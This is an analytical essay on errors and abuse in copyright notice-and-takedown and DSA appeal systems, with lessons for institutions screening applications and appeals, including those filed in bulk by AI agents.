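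These tests show how hosts respond to bad complaints but not how often they receive them. Bar-Ziv and Elkin-Koren found that 5% of copyright complaints targeted probably lawful material. If hosts acted on 70% of bad complaints, as the Dutch providers did, 3.5% of copyright complaints would remove something lawful. This figure is only an illustration, because the two percentages come from different countries, years and kinds of service. At that rate, though, 108 million requests would lead to almost 4 million removals of lawful material.

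### Counting what disappears

Erickson and Kretschmer also followed 1,839 music video parodies that users had uploaded in 2012. Four years later, 40.8% were gone. They attribute 32.9% of the removals to copyright notices. A video can also disappear because its uploader deletes it or closes their account.

Parody is a good test case because many parodies should qualify for exceptions to copyright. But no court ruled on these videos, and some were probably infringing. In a related analysis, Jacques and colleagues attributed 32.1% of the takedowns to algorithms and 6.4% to manual complaints. Automated matching therefore seems to remove more of this material than the manual notices Congress had in mind in 1998.

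In a 2020 French government survey described in the Stanford review, 33% of French internet users over 15 had shared other people's audio or video on platforms, and 13% of those had had at least one upload blocked. Of the blocked users, 58% challenged the most recent block, and 56% of the challenges succeeded. Multiplying these percentages shows that about 1.4% of French internet users, or more than 700,000 people, had an upload blocked by a platform that later reversed the block.

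That count excludes blocks that nobody contested. If those were wrong as often as the contested ones, the share would be 2.4%. People presumably contest more readily when they think they are right, which would make the true figure lower, but many who are right don't contest. A reversal also doesn't prove that the material was lawful, because a platform may restore a file to end a dispute.

Removals may also affect what people post later. Another study in the Stanford review analyzed nearly 10,000 Twitter accounts that had received takedown requests and found that they posted 3.2% fewer tweets afterward. The researchers didn't examine the content of the tweets, so part of the drop may have been in infringing tweets.

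Much of this evidence is old, and the largest audit describes Google in 2013. The EU's Digital Services Act has since created a richer source. All but small platforms must send the reasons for each removal to a public database run by the European Commission. They must also report how many decisions they reversed after complaints, along with indicators of how often their automated tools err. But the database doesn't contain the removed material, so outsiders still can't judge whether a removal was right. And platforms' reversal figures, like the French survey, mostly reflect the cases that users contested.

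### The copyright owners' objections

The finding that nearly 30% of requests were doubtful drew sharp criticism from the copyright owners' side, partly because news reports treated it as a fact about all takedown notices. Madigan and Hartline, in *Separating Fact from Fiction in the Notice and Takedown Debate*, object that the sample covers a search engine, where Google collects the links itself and users post nothing, so it contains no evidence about YouTube or Facebook. Urban and colleagues had warned against extending their numbers to all notices, but they also recommended changes to the law for the whole system, and the objection has force against those recommendations.

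Madigan and Hartline also argue, correctly, that remixes, mashups and cover versions, which made up most of the possible fair uses in the web search sample, aren't automatically fair. A cover, for example, normally needs a license. The reviewers only flagged requests with features that favored fair use, and didn't decide whether any use was fair. The 7.3% is best understood as the share of requests that a person should have read before anyone acted on them.

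Other criticisms are weaker. Madigan and Hartline say Google's compliance rate undercuts the claim that vague requests made material hard to find. But a company can grant every request without reading any of them, and seven of the ten Dutch providers complied with a complaint about an essay in the public domain. The criticism of the sample's size is also weak, because the precision of a random sample depends almost entirely on how many items it contains. A sample of 1,826 requests gives a margin of error of about 2.3 percentage points whether the archive holds one million or 108 million.

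A longer attack, Nova Southeastern University's *Google Funded Study Concludes Google Needs More Legal Protection From Small Copyright*, emphasizes that Google helped pay for the research. Urban and colleagues disclosed this and said that no funder directed the work or saw it before publication. The critic accepts that but thinks the researchers' outlook matched Google's interests anyway.

He also faults the study for lumping clerical errors together with abuse. That is a fair criticism of the headline figure, though the report does break it down by type of problem. And he thinks the researchers should have drawn a new image search sample once they saw that one person, Miller, had sent more than half of the requests in it. But Miller sent Google nearly a million requests of all kinds in those six months, so her large share of the sample was not due to chance. Redrawing the sample until it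 excluded her would have biased the result, so the researchers published it with and without her requests.

The researchers answered some of the criticism in 2017. The Takedown Project (2018), the research network that ran the study, records that they released coded material in March of that year. This is relevant to Madigan and Hartline's complaint that the datasets were secret. The same month, Urban and colleagues published a revised edition with two added appendices and some minor corrections. In June they published a response to George S. Ford's review of the study. The Stanford review calls their response to critics very persuasive, though the reviewer once worked on removals at Google.

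One gap remained. The researchers had interviewed hosts and notice senders, but nobody whose material a notice had removed.

### Infringing material that stays up

Copyright owners care more about the opposite error, in which a host leaves up material that the law requires it to remove. Few researchers have studied this error. The Stanford review notes that many existing studies come from academics or advocates who want to protect lawful speech, and it invites more data from people harmed by unlawful material.

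Evidence of how much infringing material hosts leave online comes largely from the copyright industry. In a discussion recorded in *Session 2* (2016), a speaker skeptical of both companies said that Universal Music rates YouTube's Content ID filter as 60% effective and that Sony says it missed millions of infringements. The Copyright Alliance's *Section 512* (2017) compiled the experiences of individual creators who look for infringements of their work online. The image licensors' association DMLA received over 1,200 responses to a similar survey. Such surveys can show how frustrating the process is for creators, but not what share of infringing files hosts leave online.

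A host can easily remove a lawful parody and also miss a hundred pirated films, so evidence of over-removal doesn't show that a system is too strict overall. Similarly, an institution that audited only the submissions it rejected wouldn't learn how much junk it had accepted.

### What an audit of a screening filter would need to catch

One person's complaints determined the main result in both the Israeli data and the image search sample. Seven of the 197 senders in the image sample sent 78% of its requests. Institutions that receive AI agent traffic can expect similar concentration, which can make a poor filter appear to work well.

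Suppose the benefits office receives 10,000 applications. One company files 5,000 worthless ones, and 5,000 people file one valid application each. A filter rejects everything from the company and, by mistake, 250 of the individual applications. Only 4.8% of the rejections are wrong, but 250 of the 251 rejected applicants were entitled to a hearing. An audit should therefore count applicants as well as applications. The office could also deal with the company directly, which would let it relax the filter for everyone else.

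The kind of mistake an auditor should look for depends on whether software or a person rejected the application. Automated senders of takedown notices confused similar titles and pointed to the wrong pages, while individuals used the copyright procedure to pursue grievances about privacy or insults. At the benefits office, software might discard an application because it shares phrases with a known batch of spam, while a caseworker might discard one because its tone annoyed her and record it as incomplete. An auditor would find the software's mistake by checking whether the application belonged to the batch, but would have to compare the recorded reason with the application to find the caseworker's.

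Google's web form wouldn't accept a notice without details such as an email address, and almost every request in the 2013 sample met the law's technical requirements. But the senders identified works and targets less well than those in Urban and Quilter's audit, which predated the form. Software can also fill in a required statement millions of times without anyone checking whether it is true.

The American provider's demand in the Oxford test differed because a person had to decide whether to swear to something false. If a safe harbor required the benefits office to state which rule an application broke, the filter could supply a plausible reason for every rejection. The requirement would protect applicants only if a person were responsible for the reason being correct.

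## Why do so few people contest a wrongful removal, and what helps?

An appeal procedure can correct a filter's mistakes only if wrongly excluded people use it, and most don't. The clearest figures come from Content ID, YouTube's copyright filter. According to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*, uploaders disputed 12.8 million claims that year, or 0.51%, and 67% of the disputes ended in their favor. TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024* reports that uploaders disputed fewer than 1% of claims in 2024 and that more than 65% of those disputes ended in their favor.

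Those results overstate how often anyone agreed with the uploader. The rights holder who made the claim also decides the dispute. If it doesn't answer within 30 days, the claim lapses, and YouTube counts the dispute as a success. YouTube's figures don't separate lapsed claims from those that rights holders withdrew. Plagiarism Today's *7 Takeaways from YouTube’s Copyright Transparency Report* doubts that a 30-day wait should count as a result in the uploader's favor. A rights holder may also let a sound claim lapse because the video earns too little to justify a response. Hardly anyone disputes a claim, but the 67% shows that disputes usually succeed. It doesn't measure how often claims are wrong.

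### What the dispute rates measure

Rates of contesting are much higher in surveys. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney asked 1,296 people to imagine that they or a friend had received notice of a removal after a copyright-style complaint. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society reports that 34% said they would challenge a removal they believed was wrong. In the French government survey, 58% of people with a blocked upload had challenged the latest block, and 56% of those challenges succeeded.

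YouTube's figure is a share of all claims, most of which are presumably correct. The French figure is a share of people who remembered noticing a block, and it counts one block per person. An uploader who received 200 claims and disputed only the latest would count as a challenger in the French survey, but as one dispute in 200 claims in YouTube's figure. Penney's respondents were all asked about a removal they thought was wrong, but they only had to imagine objecting, so the real rate may well be below 34%.

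Uploaders also have more at stake in some cases than in others. For over 90% of Content ID claims in 2025, the rights holder left the video online and took the advertising revenue, so a hobbyist whose video earned no money lost nothing. When a rights holder uses YouTube's public web form instead, YouTube removes the video, and uploaders contested 9.9% of those removals.

A low dispute rate is compatible with very different error rates. Successful disputes in 2025 equaled about 0.35% of all claims. Assuming each involved a wrong claim, about 1% of all claims were wrong if 34% of wronged uploaders objected, and about 10% were wrong if only 3.4% did.

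Researchers can learn more by testing the filter directly. Bechtold, Arnorsson and Peukert, in *Out of Tune?*, describe uploading several thousand videos in private mode. Content ID flagged 45% of the videos it should have left alone and missed 45% of those it should have flagged. They attribute the wrong flags to opportunistic claims by copyright trolls, not to the matching technology. The test videos were not a random sample of uploads, so the 45% isn't the share of real claims that are wrong. But the result makes it hard to conclude from a 0.51% dispute rate that the system rarely errs.

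### Why people don't object

The simplest reason is that people don't know about the removal. An uploader can see that her video is gone, but a benefits applicant who hears nothing can't tell whether her letter was discarded or the office is slow.

People who do know may fear the legal consequences, because an American counter-notice gives the complainant their address and exposes them to a federal lawsuit. Automattic (2017), the company behind WordPress.com, described the number of counter-notices it receives as "remarkably low" and blamed the fear of costly litigation rather than a lack of mistaken notices. More than a third of the takedown notices it received lacked required information. According to WILMap, many of the hosts that Urban and colleagues surveyed had received no counter-notices.

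The fear of being sued looks exaggerated, because fewer than 1% of counter-notices on YouTube lead to a lawsuit. However, the people who file counter-notices probably have the strongest cases, and a defendant who loses can owe heavy damages. The procedure also requires some legal knowledge. YouTube forwarded only 21% of the counter-notices it received over removals from the second half of 2023. It rejects those that omit required details or give a legally irrelevant reason, such as having credited the copyright owner.

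YouTube's figures for Content ID claims from the same six months show how few uploaders persist:

| Step | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Uploader disputed the claim | 4.2 million of 1.02 billion | 0.4% |
| Uploader appealed after losing the dispute | 84,665 of 1.4 million | 6% |
| Uploader neither withdrew nor deleted the video after losing the appeal | 13,486 of 81,833 | 16% |
| Uploader sent a counter-notice after the removal | 2,996 of 13,486 | 22% |

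Most people who lost a dispute did not appeal, although 54% of all appeals in that period succeeded. An uploader who loses an appeal risks a copyright strike, a mark against her channel. If the rights holder schedules the removal for seven days later, the uploader can avoid the strike by withdrawing the appeal or deleting the video.

Delay makes objecting pointless when the material matters only for a short time. In 2008 YouTube removed videos posted by John McCain's presidential campaign after copyright complaints. As the lawyer Wendy Seltzer recounts, YouTube said the statute left it no choice, and the campaign could not get the videos back until a waiting period of 10 to 14 business days had passed, even though the election was less than a month away.

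Some people object to a removal without success. Novaknown's *YouTube Pulled a Musician's Song on an AI Content Mill's Automated Claim* (2026) describes a case that the news site 404 Media uncovered. A company that posts AI-generated videos and sells an automatic takedown tool claimed to own Samantha Shokin's recording of a 19th-century Bulgarian folk song. YouTube removed her video, put a strike on her channel and rejected both of her appeals. The company had ignored Shokin, but it dropped the claim within minutes of an email from 404 Media.

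Others avoid removal by changing what they post. Dergacheva and Katzenbach (2023), in *We Learn Through Mistakes*, interviewed social media creators and found that most censored or adjusted their work in advance, partly because they could not use the appeal processes. In Penney's survey, 72% said that after a takedown they would be less likely to share things they had created themselves, and 75% would be less likely to speak or write about certain topics.

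*Privacy and Legal Automation* (Penney, 2019) found that women and people with strong privacy concerns were less willing to challenge a wrongful removal. It also found that the broader chilling effects probably fall hardest on women and poorer people, and that telling people about their legal rights can reduce those effects. An institution could explain these rights in a rejection letter at almost no cost.

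Applying Penney's 34% to the earlier base-rate example illustrates how much an appeal record can miss. Of the 90 valid submissions that the filter wrongly excluded, about 31 would lead to an appeal and 59 would never be counted. If all 31 appeals succeeded, the office would record mistakes in 3% of its exclusions, although the true share was 8.7%. These figures assume the office notified everyone. If it notified nobody, there would be no appeals and the record would show no mistakes.

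Appeal records can also hide unfairness. If second-language writers appealed half as often as other applicants, the office would find half as many mistakes in their cases, even if the filter had wrongly removed equal numbers from both groups. A low appeal rate therefore can't prove that a filter is accurate, and an institution shouldn't be able to use one as evidence that it deserves protection.

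### An experiment with an outside adjudicator

In *Using experimental evidence to improve delegated enforcement*, Fiala and Husovec (2022) tested whether an independent ruling would change people's behavior. They had 148 students at Tilburg University play a game in pairs. One student acted as the host and the other as the uploader, although the instructions never mentioned copyright or the internet. The host had 15 seconds to say whether a maze had a solution. "Yes" stood for removing the material and "no" for keeping it online, and each was the right answer half the time.

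The payoffs imitated those of notice and takedown:

- Both players started each round with 10 tokens. A removal cost the uploader 4 tokens, whether or not it was correct.
- A wrongful removal cost the host nothing. Each time the host wrongly kept something online, it added 10 percentage points to the risk of losing all its earnings from that set of five rounds.
- The uploader had 30 seconds to study the maze and could pay 2 tokens to send a counter-notice. It had a 25% chance of taking effect, in which case the host lost 1 token and could change its answer.

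Under these rules, an uploader who files a counter-notice loses at least 1 token on average. She spends 2 tokens for at most a 25% chance of recovering 4, which is worth an expected 1 token.

All the students played 15 rounds this way. For the next 15, 72 of them kept the same rules, while the other 76 gained an outside adjudicator. An uploader whose counter-notice had failed could now pay 5 tokens for a ruling, which was always correct. If she won, the host had to restore the material and pay her 8 tokens, slightly more than the 7 she had spent. If she lost, she got nothing back. Fiala and Husovec called the 5 tokens a fee but point out that it works like a deposit, since only the loser ends up paying it. They suspect that calling it a deposit would encourage more people to complain.

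| Second half of the game | Counter-notice only | With adjudicator |
|---|---|---|
| Removals that the uploader contested | 12% | 44% |
| Hosts' first answers that were wrong | 42% | 37% |
| Final outcomes that were correct | 58% | 75% |
| Host's average earnings per round | 9.44 tokens | 8.22 tokens |
| Uploader's average earnings per round | 7.24 tokens | 8.19 tokens |

Without an adjudicator, uploaders contested 20% of removals in the first half of the game, then learned to give up. With an adjudicator, they sought a ruling in 90 of the 97 cases where they could, and won 58 times. Total earnings barely changed, so the adjudicator mostly moved money from hosts to uploaders.

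The adjudicator helped mainly by correcting hosts' mistakes, which it could do only when uploaders complained. The threat of losing did less to make hosts careful. They wrongly removed less material but kept more that they should have removed, and the small fall in their overall error rate could be due to chance. Their first answers improved only on easy mazes, where 74% were correct with the adjudicator and 61% without. On harder mazes, about 55% were correct either way.

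The result is weaker than the jump from 58% to 75% suggests. The students who got the adjudicator had already reached 70% correct outcomes in the first half, so their own improvement could be due to chance. Much of the gap arose because hosts make more mistakes as they gain experience with the ordinary rules. The adjudicator was also infallible and immediate, whereas real tribunals make mistakes and take time.

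A benefits claimant may not have money for a deposit. Fiala and Husovec suggest that charities could take on cases cheaply, or that a government could subsidise the fee, as long as the institution still pays when it loses. How large that payment must be depends on how many people appeal and win. The benefits office in the earlier example saves $15 on each application it refuses unread, and 90% of applications are valid. If 34% of wrongly refused applicants appealed and won, a payment of about $49 per successful appeal would cancel the saving. If only 12% did, the payment would have to be about $139.

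### Appeals under the Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act has a similar system. When a host removes a user's content, Article 17 requires it to tell her which facts it relied on, whether it used automated tools, which law or term of service she allegedly broke, and how she can object. Under Article 20, platforms must offer a free internal complaint procedure and promptly reverse decisions that turn out to be unfounded.

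If that fails, or if the user would rather skip it, Article 21 lets her take the dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator. The body normally has 90 days to decide. A platform that loses must pay the body's fees and reimburse the user's reasonable expenses, while a user who loses doesn't have to cover the platform's costs unless she acted in clear bad faith. The rulings are not binding, although the European Commission had originally proposed that they be. Platforms only have to engage in good faith.

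People use the internal procedure heavily. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users challenged 165 million decisions through it and that platforms reversed 30% of them. Using the largest platforms' own reports, Maynard calculated in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* that they reversed 39% of the 45.3 million complaints with published outcomes in the second half of 2025. TikTok reversed 46% and YouTube 9.6%.

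The higher figure doesn't prove that complaints have become more effective, because platforms previously reported in different formats. They have now standardised their reports, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026). In one outside test, the campaign group HateAid reported illegal content and complained when platforms refused to act. The share of those complaints it won fell from 24% in 2024 to 7.2% in 2025, according to research cited by Arimont (2026) in *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)*, a question to the Commission from a member of the European Parliament.

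Very few disputes leave the platform. Maynard counted 14,989 out-of-court disputes in the same half-year, about one for every 3,000 internal complaints. Platforms lost 85.5% of the disputes that reached a decision. Many of these losses probably involved no review, so the rate is weak evidence that the platforms' own reviews are poor.

Appeals Centre Europe, one of the certified bodies, handles disputes about Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and other platforms. Its *Transparency Report* (2026) covers almost 10,300 decisions made between April 2025 and March 2026. In 72% of them, the centre ruled for the user by default because the platform had not sent the material within 30 days. Including these defaults, platforms lost 88% of the time. When staff could read the material, platforms lost 59% of all disputes and 52% of disputes about removals.

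A default win often has no practical effect. Appeals Centre Europe received more than 14,000 requests about suspended accounts. Over 5,000 were within its remit, but platforms supplied enough material for fewer than 150 decisions. Platforms also seldom report whether they have carried out its rulings. It made more than 1,000 decisions on complaints from three civil society groups, mainly about hate speech that platforms had left online, and knew of only a handful that platforms had implemented. Its decisions took 65 days on average, and it says platforms still don't clearly tell users that bodies like it exist.

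YouTube's Content ID has a better default, because a claim lapses if the rights holder doesn't answer a dispute. A benefits office could apply the same rule by automatically returning an application to the queue if nobody has reviewed the appeal within ten days. The office would then gain nothing by ignoring the appeal.

### When an AI agent files the appeal

An AI agent can remove some of the reasons people give up. It can explain a rejection letter, draft an objection in the right legal terms and meet the deadline. It could also check the status of an application every week and notice if it disappears. The appeal record would then include more of the 59 people whom the office never counted. But an agent doesn't remove the fear of a lawsuit, and it can't shorten a waiting period.

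Easier appeals also attract people with weak cases. In Fiala and Husovec's game, an uploader who expects the host to stand firm spends 7 tokens to complain and receives 12 if she wins, so she should complain only if she thinks her chance of being right is above 58%. If an agent made the counter-notice free, she would risk only the 5-token fee, and the threshold would fall to 42%. She would then come out ahead on average even if she were guessing. If the counter-notice were free but the host returned only the fee instead of paying her 8 tokens, the threshold would be 56%.

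Copyright shows how much the number of complaints can grow when one side automates. Google Search handled more than five billion takedown requests in 2025, up from 250,000 a year fifteen years earlier, according to TorrentFreak's *A DMCA “Bot War”*. Many of the 2025 requests again concerned addresses that Google had never indexed.

If agents appealed every exclusion, screening would no longer save the benefits office money. In the base-rate example, the filter excludes 1,040 of 10,000 applications. If 34% of the wrongly excluded people and 5% of the junk senders appeal, staff read about 78 appeals and leave 962 applications unread. Part of that saving comes from the 59 entitled people who gave up. If agents appeal every exclusion and staff read every appeal, staff read all 10,000 applications.

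The office will therefore want to screen appeals as well. If it uses the same AI detector, the woman who wrote her application with a chatbot will probably lose twice, because she is likely to write her appeal with the chatbot too. Limiting each person to one appeal per application would exclude fewer people with valid claims than the detector would, provided the office can tell applicants apart. A refundable deposit would discourage speculative appeals but also keep out people who can't spare the money. The office could instead penalize people who repeatedly file baseless appeals and keep the first appeal free for everyone else.

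## Who abuses complaint and appeal procedures, and what restrains them?

An office that penalizes baseless appeals has to distinguish abuse from honest mistakes. The same problem has existed in copyright law since 1998. Under its takedown procedure, anyone can get a competitor's page or a critic's video removed for weeks by filling in a form, so Congress added a penalty for lying.

### Complaints against rivals and critics

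In Urban and Quilter's 2006 audit, more than half of the complaints about Google's search results came from businesses targeting apparent competitors. Competitors do sometimes infringe copyright, so the figure shows who had a motive to complain but not how many complaints were false.

YouTube publishes a closer measure of false claims. From July to December 2023, its reviewers rejected 6.17% of the removal requests sent through its public web form as abuse, meaning they were probably deliberate false claims of ownership. They rejected another 6.48% as invalid, for example because the sender had a trademark complaint or left out required details. The abusers included people using fake names, businesses attacking competitors, "reputation managers" trying to remove unflattering videos, and "backdaters" who pretended to have published first. The abuse figure covers only what reviewers caught,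 so the 86.3% of requests that YouTube granted include any false claims they missed.

Critical reporting is a common target of false copyright notices. Techdirt's *Someone Filed a Bogus DMCA Notice to Kill a Story* (2026) describes one that briefly succeeded against an article about a search optimization company, which helps websites rank higher in search results. Butler's *Forget smear campaigns. Politicians now use copyright law to scrub the truth* (2026) reports that politicians do the same to critical news. Montti's *Google's DMCA Crisis Is Disrupting The Web. It Will Only Get Worse* (2026) describes false notices removing legitimate publishers' pages. The last two are an opinion piece and a trade press article, and they are better evidence that the abuse continues than of how common it is.

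### Flooding a competition

An applicant can also manipulate a procedure without accusing anyone. *Academic Conferences are Potentially Facing Denominator Gaming* (Shan, Gao et al., 2026) describes how someone could use AI agents to submit masses of worthless papers to a conference, expecting them all to be rejected. The scheme exploits conferences' habit of accepting a steady share of submissions, since extra submissions would then raise the number of papers accepted. NeurIPS accepted an average of 25.5% from 2021 to 2025, with a standard deviation of about half a percentage point.

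If a conference accepts a fixed share α of its submissions and reviewers reject all the fakes, the acceptance rate for genuine papers rises to α × (1 + fake papers ÷ genuine papers). Suppose it receives 10,000 genuine papers and accepts 25%, or 2,500. If an attacker adds 1,000 fakes, the conference accepts 2,750 papers, all genuine, and their acceptance rate rises to 27.5%.

Shan and colleagues estimate that generating a paper costs $2.33 and submitting it costs less than a dollar, so the whole attack would cost at most about $3,300. But the 250 extra places go to whichever papers had just missed the cut, so the attacker shares the benefit with other authors. An author with ten papers spread evenly through the rankings would gain only a quarter of an acceptance on average. A company that sells authorship and has 500 papers in the pool would gain about 12 acceptances, which might well be worth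 the money.

Other authors' chances therefore improve slightly. At three reviews per paper, reviewers would have to write 3,000 more, and hurried reviews make it more likely that a good paper loses to a worse one. Nobody has documented such an attack. Shan and colleagues tested only whether it was feasible, by having agents write one paper and submit it to OpenReview, a platform many conferences use. They withdrew it promptly.

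Flooding harms other applicants more directly when an institution works through a queue. If a permit office reads 100 applications a day, 1,000 junk applications delay everyone behind them by ten days. A company could delay a competitor's permit this way without making any false statements about the competitor, so a penalty for false complaints would not apply.

A conference can remove the incentive by deciding in advance how many papers to accept, though it would then reject good work in a strong year. Shan and colleagues also consider submission fees, quotas for each verified identity, and requiring newcomers to have an established researcher's endorsement. They oppose screening out suspected AI papers before review because it shifts the work to the chairs and disadvantages non-native speakers. A benefits office has no acceptance rate to exploit unless its staff have a target for how many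 claims to approve.

### Appeals filed in bulk

There is much less evidence that people file appeals in bulk to exhaust reviewers. The closest example is a lawsuit over counter-notices, described in Goldman's *Does 512(f) Apply Differently to Counternotices Compared to Takedown Notices?* A lawyer representing an anonymous YouTube user contested the removal of 17 videos, allegedly without watching them. At least eight allegedly contained no commentary that could support a fair use defense. The copyright owner had to sue to keep YouTube from restoring the videos. In March 2026 a federal judge in California let its claim against the lawyer proceed.

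The lawyer's alleged conduct is easy to automate. If a caseworker needs twenty minutes per appeal, 1,000 baseless appeals take up 333 hours and cost the benefits office $15,000. Rules that favor the applicant when the office is slow make baseless appeals more tempting. If unanswered appeals automatically go back to the queue after ten days, a junk sender could file enough appeals to make the office miss its deadline. But he would only get his application read, because the rule doesn't approve anything.

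### Lenz and the penalty for lying

Section 512(f) of the copyright statute makes anyone who "knowingly materially misrepresents" that material infringes liable for the resulting damages, including legal fees. The same liability applies to a user who knowingly makes a false claim that a host removed something by mistake.

The leading case is the Ninth Circuit's *Lenz v. Universal Music* (2015, amended 2016). In 2007 Stephanie Lenz posted a 29-second video of her two small children dancing to a Prince song. An assistant in Universal's legal department, who searched YouTube daily for Prince's music, decided the song was the focus of the video and added it to a list of more than 200 videos for removal. YouTube rejected Lenz's first counter-notice after Universal objected that she had not properly acknowledged the penalty of perjury. A volunteer lawyer helped her send a second, and YouTube restored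 the video in mid-July, about six weeks after removing it.

The judges held that the law authorizes fair use, so a sender is liable if it doesn't consider fair use before stating a good-faith belief that the use is unlawful. But they judged the sender by what it actually believed, following their 2004 ruling in Rossi v. Motion Picture Association. A copyright owner who considers fair use and honestly reaches an unreasonable conclusion is therefore not liable.

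Lenz also argued that Universal had been willfully blind. To prove this, she had to show that Universal believed there was a high probability that the video was fair use and deliberately avoided finding out. She had no evidence that Universal believed this. The test favors senders who never look closely enough to suspect fair use.

Judge Milan Smith, who dissented in part, would have ruled for Lenz without a trial. Universal admitted that it had not considered fair use as such, and he reasoned that someone who knows she has no basis for a statement makes a knowing misrepresentation. The majority left a jury to decide whether the assistant's check was enough, but the parties settled in 2018.

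A 2026 ruling shows how little a sender has to do before requesting a takedown. The public access television station in Waltham, Massachusetts, had YouTube remove 15 clips of city meetings posted by Channel 781, a group of volunteer journalists. A station employee had read an email and watched a YouTube video about fair use, and concluded that unedited clips didn't qualify. According to Goldman's *A 512(f) Case Survived a Motion to Dismiss. Guess What Happened Next*, the judge found that this was enough, even if the analysis was deficient, and that any wish to censor the journalists was irrelevant. EFF, a digital rights group that represents Channel 781, plans to appeal.

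Winning a section 512(f) suit brings little money. In a case that the Eleventh Circuit upheld in 2022, the plaintiff stood to gain about $400, while its lawyers had asked for more than $350,000 in fees, according to Goldman's *11th Circuit UPHOLDS a 512(f) Plaintiff Win on Appeal*. In January 2026 a New York magistrate judge recommended about $19,000 for a record label, of which only $360.63 was for lost streaming income. The defendant had never responded, so the label may not collect anything. A victim also cannot use section 512(f) to get a court order against the sender, as a Texas federal court confirmed in September 2026.

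Plaintiffs sometimes win, often because the defendant doesn't show up in court. In 2024 the game developer Bungie won against a man who admitted sending notices he knew were false. In October 2025 a publisher won against a seller who had checked only with his suppliers before swearing in a counter-notice that his listing was legitimate. In September 2026 an Oregon judge let an artist pursue a claim that a rival had knowingly used false notices to shut down her online sales.

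Section 512(f) deters senders whom the victim can find, who have money, and who left evidence of lying, but it does little to stop an impersonator with a throwaway email address.

### Oaths, trusted senders and suspensions

Sworn statements deter little abuse. The perjury penalty for takedown notices is narrow, and Goldman wrote in *A 512(f) Plaintiff Wins at Trial!* (2021) that he knew of no perjury prosecution over a takedown notice in 23 years. The oath requirement can also hurt honest people, as when it caused Lenz's first counter-notice to fail.

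There is better evidence for restricting access to the most powerful tools. YouTube reserves some tools for selected rights holders, and the record for the second half of 2023 differs sharply between those tools and the public ones.

| | Public web form | Copyright Match Tool | Enterprise Webform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests rejected as abuse | 6.17% | 0.96% | 0.00% |
| Requests rejected as invalid | 6.48% | 4.04% | 1.34% |
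| Removals that uploaders contested | 7.5% | 1.8% | 1.5% |

Across restricted removal tools, the abuse rate was less than a tenth of the web form's, partly because YouTube gives access to people with a record of valid claims. The restriction doesn't stop abusers from trying, but it confines them to a form where each request affects only a few videos and staff can review it. In Content ID, one wrong entry can lead to claims against multiple channels. A news channel once added public domain NASA footage of a Mars rover to the filter's database, and the filter then made claims against other channels that used the footage, including NASA's own.

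The earlier tests of Content ID found that even selected users make opportunistic claims. A closed list also shuts out honest newcomers. The European Union's Digital Services Act avoids this exclusion by giving approved organizations, called trusted flaggers, priority over other complainants instead of exclusive access. National regulators grant the status and can withdraw it.

Article 23 of the same act requires platforms, after a warning, to suspend users who frequently post manifestly illegal content and to stop processing, for a reasonable period, notices and complaints from people who frequently submit manifestly unfounded ones. The platform must judge each case on the number of abusive items, their share of everything the person submitted, how serious the abuse was and, where possible, the person's intention. It must explain its policy in its terms of service, with examples. Small platforms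 are exempt.

These safeguards protect people who complain often but are usually right. The deterrent is limited because a suspended complainant can return under another name unless the platform verifies identities. A complaint also counts as manifestly unfounded only if a layperson could tell without any real analysis, so a baseless one may not qualify if a language model has given it plausible reasons and citations. Platforms must report how many suspensions they impose, but there is little evidence that Article 23 has deterred anyone.

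### The Take It Down Act

The United States took a very different approach to intimate images shared without the subject's consent, including AI-generated fakes. The Take It Down Act of 2025 requires platforms that host users' content to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. According to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), a request needs a signature, contact details, enough information to find the image, and a brief statement of good-faith belief that the image is nonconsensual.

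The Federal Trade Commission can seek up to $53,088 per violation, the National Law Review reports, but a platform that removes an image in good faith is protected even if publishing it turns out to have been lawful. The act has no counter-notice procedure and no counterpart to section 512(f). It doesn't require the platform to tell the person who posted the image that it was removed.

Supporters emphasize the harm to victims. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said the law would give the public, and especially children, "recourse against digital exploitation and extortion" (FTC, 2026). Speed matters because an image can spread in hours. A copyright-style counter-notice would also be cruel, since it would put the image back online unless the victim sued someone who might be her abuser.

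Critics predict that platforms will remove lawful material because the deadline is short and they face a penalty only for leaving an image up. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which campaigns for victims of image abuse, warned before the act passed that its removal provisions lacked adequate safeguards against false reports. A political opponent or an embarrassed public figure could request the removal of a newsworthy picture that isn't an intimate image, and a platform with thousands of requests might remove it without checking.

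The removal duties took effect on 19 May 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act's Notice and Removal Requirements Enter Into Effect*. Newsroom America reported the next day that the FTC had opened a complaints website and sent warning letters to a dozen websites. In September the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) explained how victims could report a platform that missed the deadline. No penalty or documented pattern of false requests appears to have made the news since then.

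The lack of complaints about wrongful removals is weak evidence against the critics. The FTC's website takes complaints about platforms that fail to remove images or have no removal procedure, so wrongful removals won't show up there. People who never learn why their post disappeared won't complain elsewhere either.

The design makes sense when leaving something up does severe, irreversible harm and wrongly removing it usually does less. At a benefits office, wrongly discarding an application is the worse mistake, because a family can lose its home, while reading a junk application wastes $15. The deadline backed by a regulator's penalty is still worth borrowing, but it should apply to how quickly the office must correct a wrongful exclusion.

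### When the institution raises the flag

Section 512(f) would do little to restrain an institution's own filter, because a detector has no beliefs and an office that never tested it could honestly believe that every refusal was right. Under the reasoning in the Waltham case, an afternoon that one employee spent reading about AI detection might be enough to support that belief. An institution should instead have to show that relying on its filter was reasonable, with test results on its own submissions. Judge Smith's principle is useful for staff, since a caseworker who signs 500 refusals a day without reading the applications knows that she has no basis for the reasons she gives.

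Restricting senders makes more sense when the accusation comes from outsiders. A journal might receive a tip that a paper is machine-written, possibly from the author's competitor. The editor can record who sent the tip and check it herself before the paper loses its place in the queue. If the sender keeps submitting baseless tips, she can warn them and then stop reading what they send, as Article 23 provides.

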